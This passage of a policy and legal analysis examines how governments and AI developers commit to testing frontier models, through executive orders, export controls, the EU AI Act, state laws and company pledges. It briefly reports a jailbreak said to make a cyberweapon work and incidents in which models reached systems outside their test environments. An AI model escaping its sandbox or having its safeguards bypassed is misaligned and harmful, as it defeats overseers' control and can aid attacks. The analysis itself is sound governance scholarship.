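An agency can make testing a condition of buying a model. In July 2025 Trump ordered federal agencies to buy only language models that met two "unbiased AI principles", and that December the White House budget office told agencies how to put them into contracts. The testing promise could become a contract term about as quickly, and a later president could remove it. But a developer that didn't want federal contracts would have no duty to test. The president's power over purchasing is also limited, and several appeals courts found that Biden had probably exceeded it when he required contractors' staff to be vaccinated against Covid-19.

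Agencies can also use contracts to weaken safeguards. The Defense Department wanted to use Anthropic's Claude models for "all lawful purposes", but Anthropic refused to allow mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026 the department designated the company a supply-chain risk. According to Tom's Hardware's *US judge sides with Anthropic*, Trump also told every federal agency to stop using the company's technology, and Anthropic sued, alleging violations of its rights to free speech and due process. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reports that Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked the designation and then struck it down on 27 August. She observed that the department had kept pursuing work with Anthropic, which was hard to reconcile with a real fear of sabotage. But the company had waited about six months for that ruling, and it was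 still fighting another designation, under a different statute, in the D.C. Circuit.

The government can arrange to test a developer's models without buying anything. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation expanded its testing agreements with developers in May 2026. According to its parent agency, NIST (2026), developers often supply models with safeguards reduced or removed so that evaluators can thoroughly examine dangerous abilities. The agreements allow evaluators to test in classified settings and respond quickly to new advances, but only with the developer's consent.

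### The executive order of June 2026

President Trump planned to make this cooperation more formal on 21 May, but cancelled the signing ceremony about three hours beforehand. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, had called him that morning to relay an industry worry that voluntary review could become licensing. The draft would have given the government access to a model for up to 90 days before release. Some industry officials had wanted 14 days, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

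On 2 June, Trump signed a version with a 30-day limit. The order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave agencies 60 days to set up a classified process for measuring the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". A developer may ask whether its model qualifies. It may then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners", whom the government helps to choose. The order disclaims any mandatory licensing and gives nobody a right to enforce it in court.

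Forlini (2026) reported in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that officials showed the framework to several large developers on 4 August but had no plans to publish it. The companies at the meeting agreed to take part. According to Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026), the public still didn't know the threshold, which models it covered or who the trusted partners were.

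The NSA director can change this threshold without a vote, a public notice or another government's consent. But it would be a poor way to carry out an international promise, because other governments couldn't see what the threshold was or whether it had changed. The threshold also covers only cyber capabilities, so a model dangerous in other ways might never meet it.

Frazier and Rozenshtein supported the draft but acknowledged that participating companies would release their models later than others, and that officials could favour some companies when choosing trusted partners. They thought the alternative was worse, because officials would still seek access to models through private contacts, on terms that varied from case to case.

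### The suspension of Mythos 5 and Fable 5

On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department restricted two models without their developer's agreement. It sent Anthropic a letter directing it to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (Anthropic, 2026) announced that the company would disable both models for all customers to be sure of complying. Anthropic had no reliable way to sort its users by nationality. The department also threatened criminal charges in the letter, according to PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models*, which cites Bloomberg.

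*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) describes how the administration and Anthropic disagreed about the danger. Sacks wrote that a partner trusted by both sides, reportedly Amazon, had demonstrated a jailbreak (a way around a model's safeguards) that could make a cyberweapon work. In his account, the administration asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and the company refused. Anthropic replied that the technique had found only a few minor, already known vulnerabilities that other public models could also find.

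Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick partly lifted the controls on 26 June, allowing Anthropic's foreign staff and a list of approved organisations access to Mythos 5. In his letter, he reserved the right to change the list "at any time" and noted that Anthropic had committed to work with the government on "protocols and standards" (Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*, 2026). He lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, eighteen days after imposing them, once Anthropic added safeguards (the Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s advanced Mythos and Fable models*).

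### Whether using a model is an export

The June directive was an "is informed" letter, which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) uses to tell one company privately that it now needs a licence for certain exports. BIS had often sent such letters to companies selling chips to China, but Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) calls the breadth of this one unprecedented.

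Bloomberg later published the letter, and Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* examines its legal basis. Commerce cited a regulation on military-intelligence uses in certain countries, including China and Russia. But the letter covered foreign nationals from all countries and did not identify any military-intelligence use. The letter also cited a provision of the Export Control Reform Act on interim controls for emerging technologies.

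Commerce's harder problem is that a licence requirement applies only to exports. Sending model weights abroad is clearly an export, and letting a foreign employee in California handle them probably is too, because the regulations treat a "release" of technology to a foreign person as an export to that person's country. But an ordinary user sends a prompt and receives an answer without seeing the weights. BIS said in 2016 that potential access to a technology isn't a release if it doesn't reveal the technology, and it has treated cloud computing as a service outside its export rules.

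The government could reply that users can copy a model's abilities through distillation, which means asking it a huge number of questions and training another model on the answers. But the regulations don't treat sharing object code (the form of a program that a computer runs) with a foreigner in the United States as an export, even though engineers can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. Rozenshtein suggests instead that some answers might themselves be controlled technology, such as those that help someone build a tool for cyberattacks. That could justify blocking those answers, but a ban on all foreign use would need evidence that Anthropic's filters don't work. The House of Representatives had passed a bill in January to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests many members doubted the existing law went that far.

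No court had settled the question when the controls ended. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer, had sued a week earlier, on 23 June, to have the order vacated (The Next Web (2026)). It argued that Commerce had exceeded the Export Control Reform Act, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026). The Act exempts export-control decisions from the Administrative Procedure Act, the usual basis for suing an agency, so a developer can mainly argue that the government went beyond the statute or violated the Constitution.

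Members of Congress also had trouble finding out how Commerce had made the decision. Four House members, two from each party, asked what criteria the department had used and whether it had followed the statute's procedure for identifying emerging technologies (Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026)). BIS head Jeffrey Kessler told a House committee in July that the department's letter had not gone through interagency review and hadn't needed to, according to S&P Global (2026).

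### Speed against predictability

Supporters of this power can point to how quickly it worked. If a model already in public use turns out to help people attack hospitals or power stations, the government may have only hours to act, and even an emergency regulation could be too slow. Christakis (2026), in *The Anthropic episode*, acknowledges that the order may have reflected a legitimate cybersecurity concern. The power also gives developers a reason to accept voluntary testing. When asked what would happen if another company didn't come forward, Kessler said developers now knew that BIS had "tools at our disposal" to limit the spread of their models.

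That remark also supports the critics, who say the voluntary framework isn't fully voluntary. The June order's disclaimer covers only licensing requirements created by its own section on frontier models. The order leaves the agencies' existing powers untouched, so Commerce could require a licence from one company without contradicting the text, though the companies that had just won the disclaimer could reasonably have expected otherwise. Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* calls export control the "fastest and least answerable" instrument available to the administration.

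The remedy was also blunt. Rasser's *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (2026) argues that the government lacks both a standard way to assess frontier models and proportionate responses when it finds a problem. The shutdown took away a tool that allied countries were using for cyber defence. CSIS's *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma* warns that such controls encourage foreign buyers to switch to other suppliers, even inferior ones.

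The critics have the better argument about secrecy. A government can act within hours and still publish its criteria beforehand and give the developer its evidence soon afterwards. Anthropic itself supports letting governments block unsafe releases, provided that a statute sets out a fair and transparent process. Such a statute could let an official suspend a model immediately for, say, fourteen days, after which a technical panel would have to confirm the finding.

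The June suspension is a weaker precedent for an international agreement than it looks. It restricted who could use two finished models, but Anthropic could still train larger ones with American staff. The official who imposed the restriction lifted it eighteen days later without consulting any other government.

### Export controls with a published number

BIS can move almost as quickly with a public rule. On 16 November 2026 it filed an interim final rule on foreign data centres that rent out advanced chips, and the rule took effect three days later, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). BIS (2026) attributes the text to the Treasury and the National Security Council.

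Exporters now need a licence if they know that advanced chips are going to a data centre that will provide more than 12 million units of "total processing performance" to a company based in China, Macau or another listed country. That is roughly 760 H100s, which would take about sixteen days to reach the MIRI draft's ban threshold of 10²⁴ FLOP. BIS is taking comments until 19 January 2027, two months after the rule began to apply. It can also add countries to the list, or tell a particular company that it needs a licence (National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026)).

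This is close to what an adjustable agreement needs, because the limit is a number that other governments can read and BIS can revise in days. Like other export controls, though, it doesn't apply to American developers who train models in the United States.

Rules that officials can change this easily are also easy to trade away. In April 2025 the administration banned sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China. It allowed them again a few months later, and in December it approved the much more powerful H200. *Congress Enters the Chip Wars* (Khawam, 2026) describes the AI OVERWATCH Act, a bill that would slow such reversals. A House committee approved it 42 to 2 in January. Commerce would have to notify Congress at least 30 days before licensing certain chips for China, and Congress could block the sale by joint resolution. The bill copies a procedure for arms sales, under which members of Congress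 have introduced about 300 such resolutions since the 1970s without stopping a sale. The bill's main effect would probably be to make officials defend their decisions in public. It would also freeze its chip thresholds for at least two years, far too long for a limit that the parties to an agreement want to review every six months.

### Regulations under existing statutes

An ordinary regulation takes longer because the agency usually has to publish a proposal, invite comments and respond to them. In September 2024, for example, the Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a rule requiring developers to report quarterly, building on Biden's executive order. It hadn't issued a final version when Trump revoked the order four months later.

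The same procedure protects a regulation once it is final. In 1983 the Supreme Court ruled that the Reagan administration couldn't drop a rule on airbags and automatic seat belts without properly explaining the change. A new president who wanted to repeal a testing rule would therefore need months and a reasoned case. Developers can also sue, and they would have a good chance of defeating a general training limit that rested on today's statutes. They would be much less likely to defeat a reporting duty.

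### The EU AI Act: a statute that can be adjusted

Unlike American law, the EU's AI Act imposes binding duties on developers, sets a compute threshold, and lets a regulator change that threshold. Under Article 51, a general-purpose model is presumed to pose systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model meeting the threshold, or of learning that it will. The developer must then evaluate the model (including by having testers attack it), reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents, and protect the model against theft.

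A model above the compute threshold is presumed to pose systemic risk, but its developer can argue that it doesn't, and the Commission decides. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, for example after a warning from its scientific panel. A developer that disagrees can ask for a reassessment six months after the designation.

The Commission can raise or lower the number through a *delegated act*, a legal measure that changes limited parts of a law without a new vote on the law itself.

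1. The Commission consults experts from the member states and drafts the change.
2. It adopts the act and sends it to the European Parliament and the Council.
3. They have three months to object, and either can extend this by another three. Parliament needs a majority of all its members to object, and the Council needs a qualified majority.
4. If neither objects, the act enters into force. It can do so sooner if both confirm that they won't object.

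Parliament and the Council can also revoke the Commission's power. The Act granted it for five years from August 2024, and it renews automatically for further five-year periods unless Parliament or the Council objects. Elected politicians therefore keep a veto without having to approve every new number.

Developers' duties could therefore lag behind an international adjustment. If the parties to a treaty lowered its threshold to 10²⁴ FLOP, the Commission might be able to accept the change for the EU at once, but developers would have no matching duty until the delegated act took effect, probably at least three months later. In the meantime, the Commission could designate the most worrying models individually. The treaty could also give every party six months to bring its domestic rules into line.

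A developer that breaks these rules, intentionally or through negligence, risks a fine of up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission must hear the developer before fining it, and the EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine. The Commission may also order a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. However, the Act contains no cap on training, and adding one would take new legislation because the Commission couldn't do it by delegated act.

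Governments without an AI Act of their own have less existing law to rely on. Schwab and colleagues found that duties outside the EU mostly fall on businesses that use or distribute AI, usually because an older law already regulated those businesses. A promise by these governments to keep untested models out of their hospitals or banks would be much more credible than a promise to have the models tested.

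### State laws in the United States

Some American states have passed laws on advanced AI before Congress has. California's Senate Bill 53 and New York's RAISE Act both cover models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and place their main duties on developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue.

| | California | New York |
|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | January 2026 | January 2027 |
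| Time to report a serious incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
| Who receives the report | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

Neither state tests the models itself. A large developer must publish a framework describing how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, and California law requires it to follow that framework. A company can still choose fairly weak tests. Illinois House Bill 3506, introduced in February 2025, proposed a stronger check, a yearly audit by an outside firm.

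The state thresholds are harder to adjust than the European one. California's Department of Technology must review the definitions every year from 2027 and recommend changes, but the legislature has to enact them.

Whether a federal agreement could override these state laws depends on its form. A non-binding deal could not. An executive order can't cancel a state law by itself either, and in December 2025 Trump instead told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. A sole executive agreement might displace a state law that conflicts with it, as happened to California's insurance law in *Garamendi*. A self-executing treaty or a federal statute would be a much firmer basis, because the Constitution puts both above state law.

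International and state rules do not conflict if a developer can obey both. If an agreement lowered the international threshold to 10²⁵ FLOP, developers could follow it and still meet California's duties, which start at 10²⁶. If the parties later raised the threshold to 10²⁷, California could keep applying its lower threshold unless federal law prevented it.

A flexible federal statute might block state duties on AI developers even if it doesn't mention the states. In the 1990s Massachusetts penalised companies that did business with Burma, and Congress then passed sanctions that the president could tighten or lift as conditions changed. In *Crosby v. National Foreign Trade Council* (2000), the Supreme Court struck down the Massachusetts law, partly because a fixed state penalty undermined the president's ability to adjust the pressure. If Congress let the president adjust AI limits, developers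 could make the same argument against California's duties, so Congress should specify in the statute which state duties remain in force.

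## Company pledges, and how companies and governments answer for broken ones

Outside the EU and a few American states, developers that test their models before release usually do so because they have pledged to. Company pledges are often more detailed than anything governments have agreed to, and a company can change its own pledge faster than any executive branch can change a treaty.

### The Seoul commitments

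On 21 May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, the British and South Korean governments announced that sixteen companies had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They included Google, Meta, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, along with Zhipu in China and G42 in the United Arab Emirates. Four more joined later, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. (METR is a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models.)

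Each company pledged to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in France in February 2025. *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (AGORA, 2024) requires the framework to set thresholds above which severe risks would be intolerable and to explain how the company will stay below them. Each company also pledged not to develop or deploy a model whose risks it could not keep below the thresholds.

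The companies' approaches "may evolve", but the companies must explain any change and their reasons for it in public updates. They don't need anyone's approval to make a change, and there is no deadline for explaining it. It's unclear how much the approaches may change. The text defines them as everything in its eight numbered paragraphs, one of which contains the promise not to develop a model whose risks are too high. A company could argue that it may drop even this promise if it gives public reasons. A critic could answer that companies may change how they manage severe risks but must continue to manage them.

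Someone drafting an international agreement could also use the companies' statement that their thresholds "should align with relevant international agreements to which their home governments are party". If governments agreed on a threshold for testing and later lowered it, the companies would already have said that theirs should follow, so none would have to sign anything new. However, "should" is weak, and the statement is about levels of risk rather than training compute.

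### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. It calls for four layers of control, which Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes in detail:

- The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and makes sure that they don't hack into other systems.
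- An internal team checks that these controls work and that someone fixes any problems.
- An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
- An independent committee of the board receives reports from the internal teams and the auditor.

Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had all recently disclosed incidents in which models reached systems outside their test environments, which probably explains the wording about hacking.

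The Accord creates no legal duties, though Trump called it morally binding. It also sets no common testing method and names no government-appointed auditor, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out, so each company can choose its own method and auditor. The signatories accept in the text that it may make sense to turn these steps into law as the technology develops, according to The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported the next day that the administration was considering this.

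On 4 October Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Its members include Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) lists three leaders besides Clayton, including Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). The force is to coordinate federal policy and report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days, by about the start of February 2027. Neither task gives it power over a company that ignores the Accord.

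It has nevertheless made the Accord more specific. On 3 December, members of the administration's AI task force met the companies and set deadlines. Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* lists them. The companies agreed to form the internal team and hire the external auditor by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027. They said only that they "will aim" to have a board committee meet by the January date.

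This took nine weeks and required no new signatures. Outsiders can check whether a company has hired an auditor by a given day, and nothing in the original text was as easy to check. But the same people could postpone the dates at another meeting.

### How Anthropic changed its own policy

In September 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, in which it committed to pause training more capable models if its safety measures fell behind the standards it had set. The promise was unusually firm for a company, but Anthropic's board could change the policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which appoints some of the company's directors. Anthropic also promised to publish any new version before it took effect.

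The company used this power several times. In May 2025, for example, it narrowed the range of insiders that its stricter security standard had to guard against, days before releasing the first model that required that standard.

Version 3.0 took effect on 24 February 2026 and dropped the general promise to pause. Anthropic would now consider holding back only if it had a significant lead over its competitors. Anthropic replaced the old limits with public safety goals, progress reports on those goals, and regular reports on its models' risks.

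Anthropic argued that if one developer stopped while others continued, the developers with the weakest safeguards would set the pace, and the world could be less safe. It had also hoped its policy would encourage governments to act, but they had moved slowly.

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for limits on advanced AI, recommends in its *AI Safety Index* (2026) that Anthropic reverse the change. The institute found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or dropped pledges to pause, some by adding conditions about competitors. Its reviewers thought this had undermined safety frameworks across the industry.

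A promise to pause matters most when pausing would put a company at a disadvantage, usually because a competitor is close behind. The new condition releases Anthropic from its promise in that situation. Anthropic's argument about pausing alone may well be right, but competitors were already racing in 2023, so the same argument was a reason not to make the promise in the first place.

Anthropic gave public reasons for the change, as the Seoul commitments require. It may therefore have kept those commitments while abandoning the clearest example of what they were meant to produce.

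Anthropic and OpenAI have endorsed having the option to slow or pause development, and Google DeepMind's chief executive has said he would support a pause. According to the Future of Life Institute, this support depends on well-funded companies in several countries, including the United States and China, stopping at the same time on terms that others can verify. Only governments could realistically arrange such a pause. The companies haven't defined what would start a pause, what would end it or who would decide.

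### Embedded evaluators

Companies can also add to their pledges. On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, and Anthropic committed to embedding outside evaluators within the company. Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the same.

An evaluator who works inside a company could notice a skipped test before the model's release, while an auditor who visits periodically might learn of it months later. The Accord, which came seventeen days after Amodei's essay, requires only an external auditor or evaluator. The December deadlines Reuters lists also cover auditors but don't mention embedded evaluators, so the weaker commitment is the one with a deadline.

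An evaluator's independence is hard to secure if the company chooses and pays the evaluator. The Future of Life Institute now asks companies whether their evaluators have financial or governance ties to them or depend on them commercially. American securities rules address a similar problem by requiring listed companies to announce a financial auditor's resignation or dismissal within four business days. AI companies could promise to do the same for their evaluators. California has also passed laws that set up a process for validating AI auditors, according to Crowell & Moring.

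| Pledge | Who can change it? | Whom must they tell? |
|---|---|---|
| Seoul commitments | Each company, for its own approach | The public, with reasons, but by no fixed date |
| White House Accord | The signatories together; any company can stop complying | Nobody |
| Anthropic's policy | Anthropic's board | The public, under the company's own rule |
| Embedded evaluators | Each company | Nobody |

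### Scoring the companies

The *AI Safety Index* is the broadest recent attempt to grade companies' safety practices. The institute collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June 2026, covering 37 indicators in six areas, and sent each company a 35-question survey. Seven outside experts then graded the companies. Not every expert graded every area, and each could decide how to weight the indicators. The overall score is the average of the six area scores, on the US scale where an A is 4.0.

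| Company | Overall grade | Score | Grade for its safety framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | B- |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | C |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | C- |
| Z.ai (Zhipu) | D- | 0.88 | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | D- |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | D |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | F |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | F |

Anthropic ranked first in the index a few months after dropping its promise to pause. This was possible because the index mainly measures what companies do and disclose, and only one of its 37 indicators is about the Seoul commitments. A company that made many promises and broke some could score higher than one that made few and kept them.

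The evidence has other limits. The institute couldn't check companies' claims and had to assume that official reports were truthful. Alibaba Cloud, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral didn't answer the survey, and poor disclosure can look the same as poor safety. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that several of the graders share the institute's concerns about advanced AI. Mistral told Axios that the index penalises developers who publish their models' weights, because their customers decide which safeguards to add.

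In February 2025, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, found that most of the sixteen original signatories of the Seoul commitments, including Meta, xAI and Mistral, had failed to meet every part of the promise (Journal of Cyber Policy's *New Report from The Midas Project Finds AI Companies Fell Short* (2025)). METR counted twelve companies with published safety policies when twenty had signed. Publishing a document is the easiest part of the promise to keep and to check.

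### A skipped test: acting against the company

Four developers agreed at the Bletchley summit in November 2023 to open their systems to testing before deployment, but some may not have kept this pledge. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* cites a Politico report that by late April 2024 three of the four had yet to give Britain's AI Safety Institute access for this testing. The institute had no legal power to demand it.

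Outsiders may not know that a company has skipped or rushed a safety test unless its staff tell them. In July 2024, the *Washington Post* reported that OpenAI employees said the company had squeezed safety tests for GPT-4o into one week. OpenAI denied cutting corners. Some companies make such disclosures harder. According to the Future of Life Institute, Meta has a reasonable whistleblowing policy but undermines it by enforcing a non-disparagement agreement.

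The FTC can act against deceptive business practices without proving that the company meant to deceive. It has to show that a statement or omission was likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that mattered to them. In 2024 it accused DoNotPay, which sold an AI "robot lawyer", of never testing whether the product worked as well as a human lawyer. The company settled for $193,000 and agreed not to make such claims without evidence.

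The penalty for a first offence is often small, because the FTC usually can't fine a company until it has broken an earlier order. In 2011 Facebook settled charges over its privacy promises, and in 2019 it paid $5 billion for violating the resulting order. Enforcement also depends on who runs the agency. In December 2025 the FTC cancelled a year-old order against Rytr, an AI writing service, because it considered the order a burden on innovation. The FTC's chairman now helps lead the force that coordinates AI policy with the companies.

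Deception law works much better against a false statement than against a change of policy. If a developer claims to have tested a model when it hasn't, the FTC has a good case. If the developer announces before the release that it no longer tests every model, the FTC will find it much harder to use the old promise against it, unless the developer never intended to keep that promise. Anthropic's customers could read the new policy and decide whether to stay.

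Investors can sue too, but they have to prove that the company knowingly or recklessly made a false statement that cost them money. In April 2010 an explosion at a Massey Energy coal mine killed 29 people. Massey had told investors that safety was its first priority, and shareholders alleged that its safety record contradicted this. The case settled for $265 million. In 2019 an appeals court rejected a claim against the insurer Cigna because its statements about obeying the rules were too general for investors to rely on. Investors would have little to sue over if a company skipped a test but no accident or fall in the share price resulted.

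A customer such as a hospital can write the test into its contract. It could then leave or claim damages just by showing that the company broke the contract. The Seoul commitments and the Accord almost certainly aren't contracts, because the companies described them as voluntary and received nothing definite in return. They could still matter in court. Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) notes that such commitments can shape what people consider reasonable conduct, even for companies that didn't sign. Someone injured by an untested model could cite the Accord as evidence of what a careful developer does.

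Directors are harder to hold liable. Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, lets shareholders sue directors on the company's behalf for failing in bad faith to oversee its central risks. In 2019 the state's supreme court let such a case proceed against the directors of Blue Bell, an ice cream maker whose contaminated products had killed three people. The board had no food safety committee and no regular way of discussing the subject. The Accord's board committees would give directors of AI companies a better defence against such a suit. But if a committee received a report about skipped tests and did nothing, the report would be strong evidence against its members.

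State laws like California's make some of these broken promises illegal even if nobody can prove deception or loss, but the wording of the promise still matters. In February 2026 the Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had broken California's law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its own framework required. OpenAI replied that the framework required them only for models that also had another capability. Anthropic keeps a separate framework for the California law, so its Responsible Scaling Policy remains voluntary.

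Antitrust law can also discourage companies from working together to keep a promise. Crowell & Moring reports that plaintiffs have filed antitrust suits over alleged coordination to "pace" AI development, and warns that regular meetings under the Accord could raise similar concerns.

### The same test: acting against the government

Suppose a government has promised other governments that its developers will run the test, and does nothing when a developer skips it. If the promise is in a treaty, another party can demand that the government end the breach and repair any damage. That party would have to show either that the treaty required the government to ensure the test was run, or that the government had failed to take reasonable steps. Without an accident, there may be little damage to repair.

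The injured government may have no court to go to. The International Court of Justice can decide a case only if both states have accepted its jurisdiction, and a state can withdraw its acceptance for future cases. The United States did this in 2005, a year after the Court ruled in favour of the Mexican prisoners whose case led to *Medellín*. A government could also ignore a judgment against it.

When one government breaks a treaty, the injured government can take countermeasures, which means suspending some of its own obligations to the government that broke it. It must first ask that government to comply and offer to negotiate. The countermeasures must be proportionate and, as far as possible, reversible.

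In 1978 France stopped Pan Am from switching to a smaller aircraft in London on its flights to Paris. The United States believed this broke the two countries' air transport agreement and ordered Air France to suspend its flights to Los Angeles. The two governments agreed on arbitration before the order took effect. The arbitrators decided that Pan Am could change aircraft and that the American response had been lawful.

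As a countermeasure to a skipped test, a government would do better to suspend an obligation in another field, such as trade, if the treaty allows it. Stopping tests of its own models, or no longer sharing warnings about incidents, would add to the danger.

If the promise was non-binding, breaking it is not a legal breach, so other governments can't take countermeasures. They can still respond with unfriendly but lawful acts, such as ending talks, as China did with the maritime dialogue in 2022, or refusing to sell certain chips. These responses require no proof that the promise was broken, which makes them fast but also easy to misuse.

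People may also be able to sue their own government. In 2019 the Dutch Supreme Court ordered the government to cut greenhouse gas emissions by at least 25 percent from 1990 levels by the end of 2020. No treaty bound the Netherlands to that number, but the court used the international consensus behind it to interpret the state's human rights duties. An American court would be unlikely to do the same for AI, because American courts usually require plaintiffs to show a personal injury, and in the methyl bromide case one refused to enforce decisions made by the parties to a treaty.

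| Who could act | What they would need to prove | What they could achieve |
|---|---|---|
| **Against the company** | | |
| FTC | The company misled customers about something important to them | An order, then fines for breaking it |
| Investors | A knowing or reckless falsehood that cost them money | Damages |
| A customer whose contract requires the test | A breach of the contract | Damages, or an end to the contract |
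| Shareholders acting for the company | The directors ignored a central risk in bad faith | Damages paid to the company |
| Staff | Nothing | Publicity, or losses to the company if they resign |
| **Against the government** | | |
| Another party to a treaty | A breach, or a failure to take reasonable steps | An end to the breach, reparation or countermeasures |
| A participant in a non-binding deal | Nothing | Lawful retaliation |
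| People in the country | A duty in domestic law, and often personal harm | A court order |
| The legislature | Nothing | Hearings, limits on spending or a new statute |
| Voters | Nothing | A new government |

### Are companies easier to hold to their word?

There is a good case that companies are easier to hold to their pledges than governments. A company can't refuse a court's jurisdiction the way a state can. A judge can make it hand over internal documents, which are often the only way to prove that a test never took place. More people have a reason to sue a company, and a court can seize its money if it refuses to pay. By contrast, a foreign government would struggle to show that the US government had tolerated an untested model, because the threshold in the American testing framework isn't public.

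But most of these advantages help people whom a company has deceived or injured, and do much less for people who only wanted it to keep its promise. Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause without breaking any law that critics have identified, and without giving the year's notice that the United States had to give before leaving the Paris Agreement. A company can also reduce its legal risk by promising less. Mistral, which has no published safety framework, has made far fewer specific statements that the FTC could test than Anthropic has.

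One argument that governments are easier to hold to their word than companies is that a binding promise stays in force until the government formally withdraws, even if its policy changes. Other governments can also retaliate without going to court, and legislatures and voters can punish a broken promise even if it was never legally binding. But these remedies are less reliable than they look. A government that controls the legislature has little to fear from hearings, voters rarely choose a government over one technical commitment, and countries that depend on American chips or models may not want to retaliate.

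On balance, companies are easier to hold to specific statements about what they have already done, and governments to binding promises about what they will do. A skipped test could count as a false statement or a broken promise, depending on how the parties word the duty. If a developer had to publish a signed statement before each release naming the tests, their dates and the evaluator, skipping a test would mean publishing a false statement or visibly failing to publish one. The FTC and investors could use a false statement in court. If a treaty also required governments to collect and share these statements, the other parties to the treaty would have evidence too.

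## Judging how long each kind of commitment lasts

A duty to publish test statements is useful only while governments honor it. There is some evidence that governments keep formal agreements longer than informal ones, as drafters often assume, but most of it comes from agreements very different from one whose AI threshold changes every few months.

### Do treaties outlast executive agreements?

Nyarko (2019), in *Giving the Treaty a Purpose*, found that Article II treaties last longer than executive agreements. He used survival analysis, a statistical method for studying how long things last, on 7,966 agreements that the United States concluded between 1982 and 2012, according to his own summary. He counted an agreement as ended when the State Department dropped it from *Treaties in Force*, its list of current agreements. At any given age, a treaty was more likely to still be listed than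 a comparable executive agreement, even after he allowed for the subject, the partner country, the president and how divided the government was.

Presidents may choose the treaty form for deals they already expect to last, and those deals might have lasted just as long if made as executive agreements. Sending an AI deal to the Senate therefore may not make it last longer. Comparing agreements on the same subject only partly accounts for this selection effect, because two defence agreements with the same ally can have very different prospects.

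The president doesn't always choose the form of an agreement. Swaine points out in *Samsons or Methuselahs?* that the Senate insisted on a treaty for SALT II, the 1979 agreement on American and Soviet strategic weapons. Senators may be more likely to insist when a deal has large benefits or drawbacks, and such deals may last longer whatever their form. Swaine also doubts that time on the State Department's list measures reliability. An agreement that everyone ignores can stay on the list for decades, and the list doesn't record whether an agreement ended because the United States withdrew, its partner did, or both replaced it with a better one.

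Koremenos (2019) makes the most damaging criticism in *Duration ≠ Seriousness of Commitment*, which is that Nyarko didn't account for how long the parties meant each agreement to last. Koremenos's random sample of 234 agreements from around the world included 76 that involved the United States. Among those 76, executive agreements were far more likely than treaties to deal with unpredictable conditions and to have an end date.

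One of Nyarko's examples is the International Coffee Agreement of 1962, which set export quotas. Brazil and Colombia wanted to lock in their large shares, while African producers expected to grow. They could agree because the quotas would expire. Governments changed the distribution in 1968, 1976 and 1983, and Brazil's share fell from 39.2 to 30.8 percent between the first agreement and the last. If governments replaced an AI agreement every year to set a new threshold, it would appear in Nyarko's data as a series of agreements that ended early, even if the cooperation never stopped.

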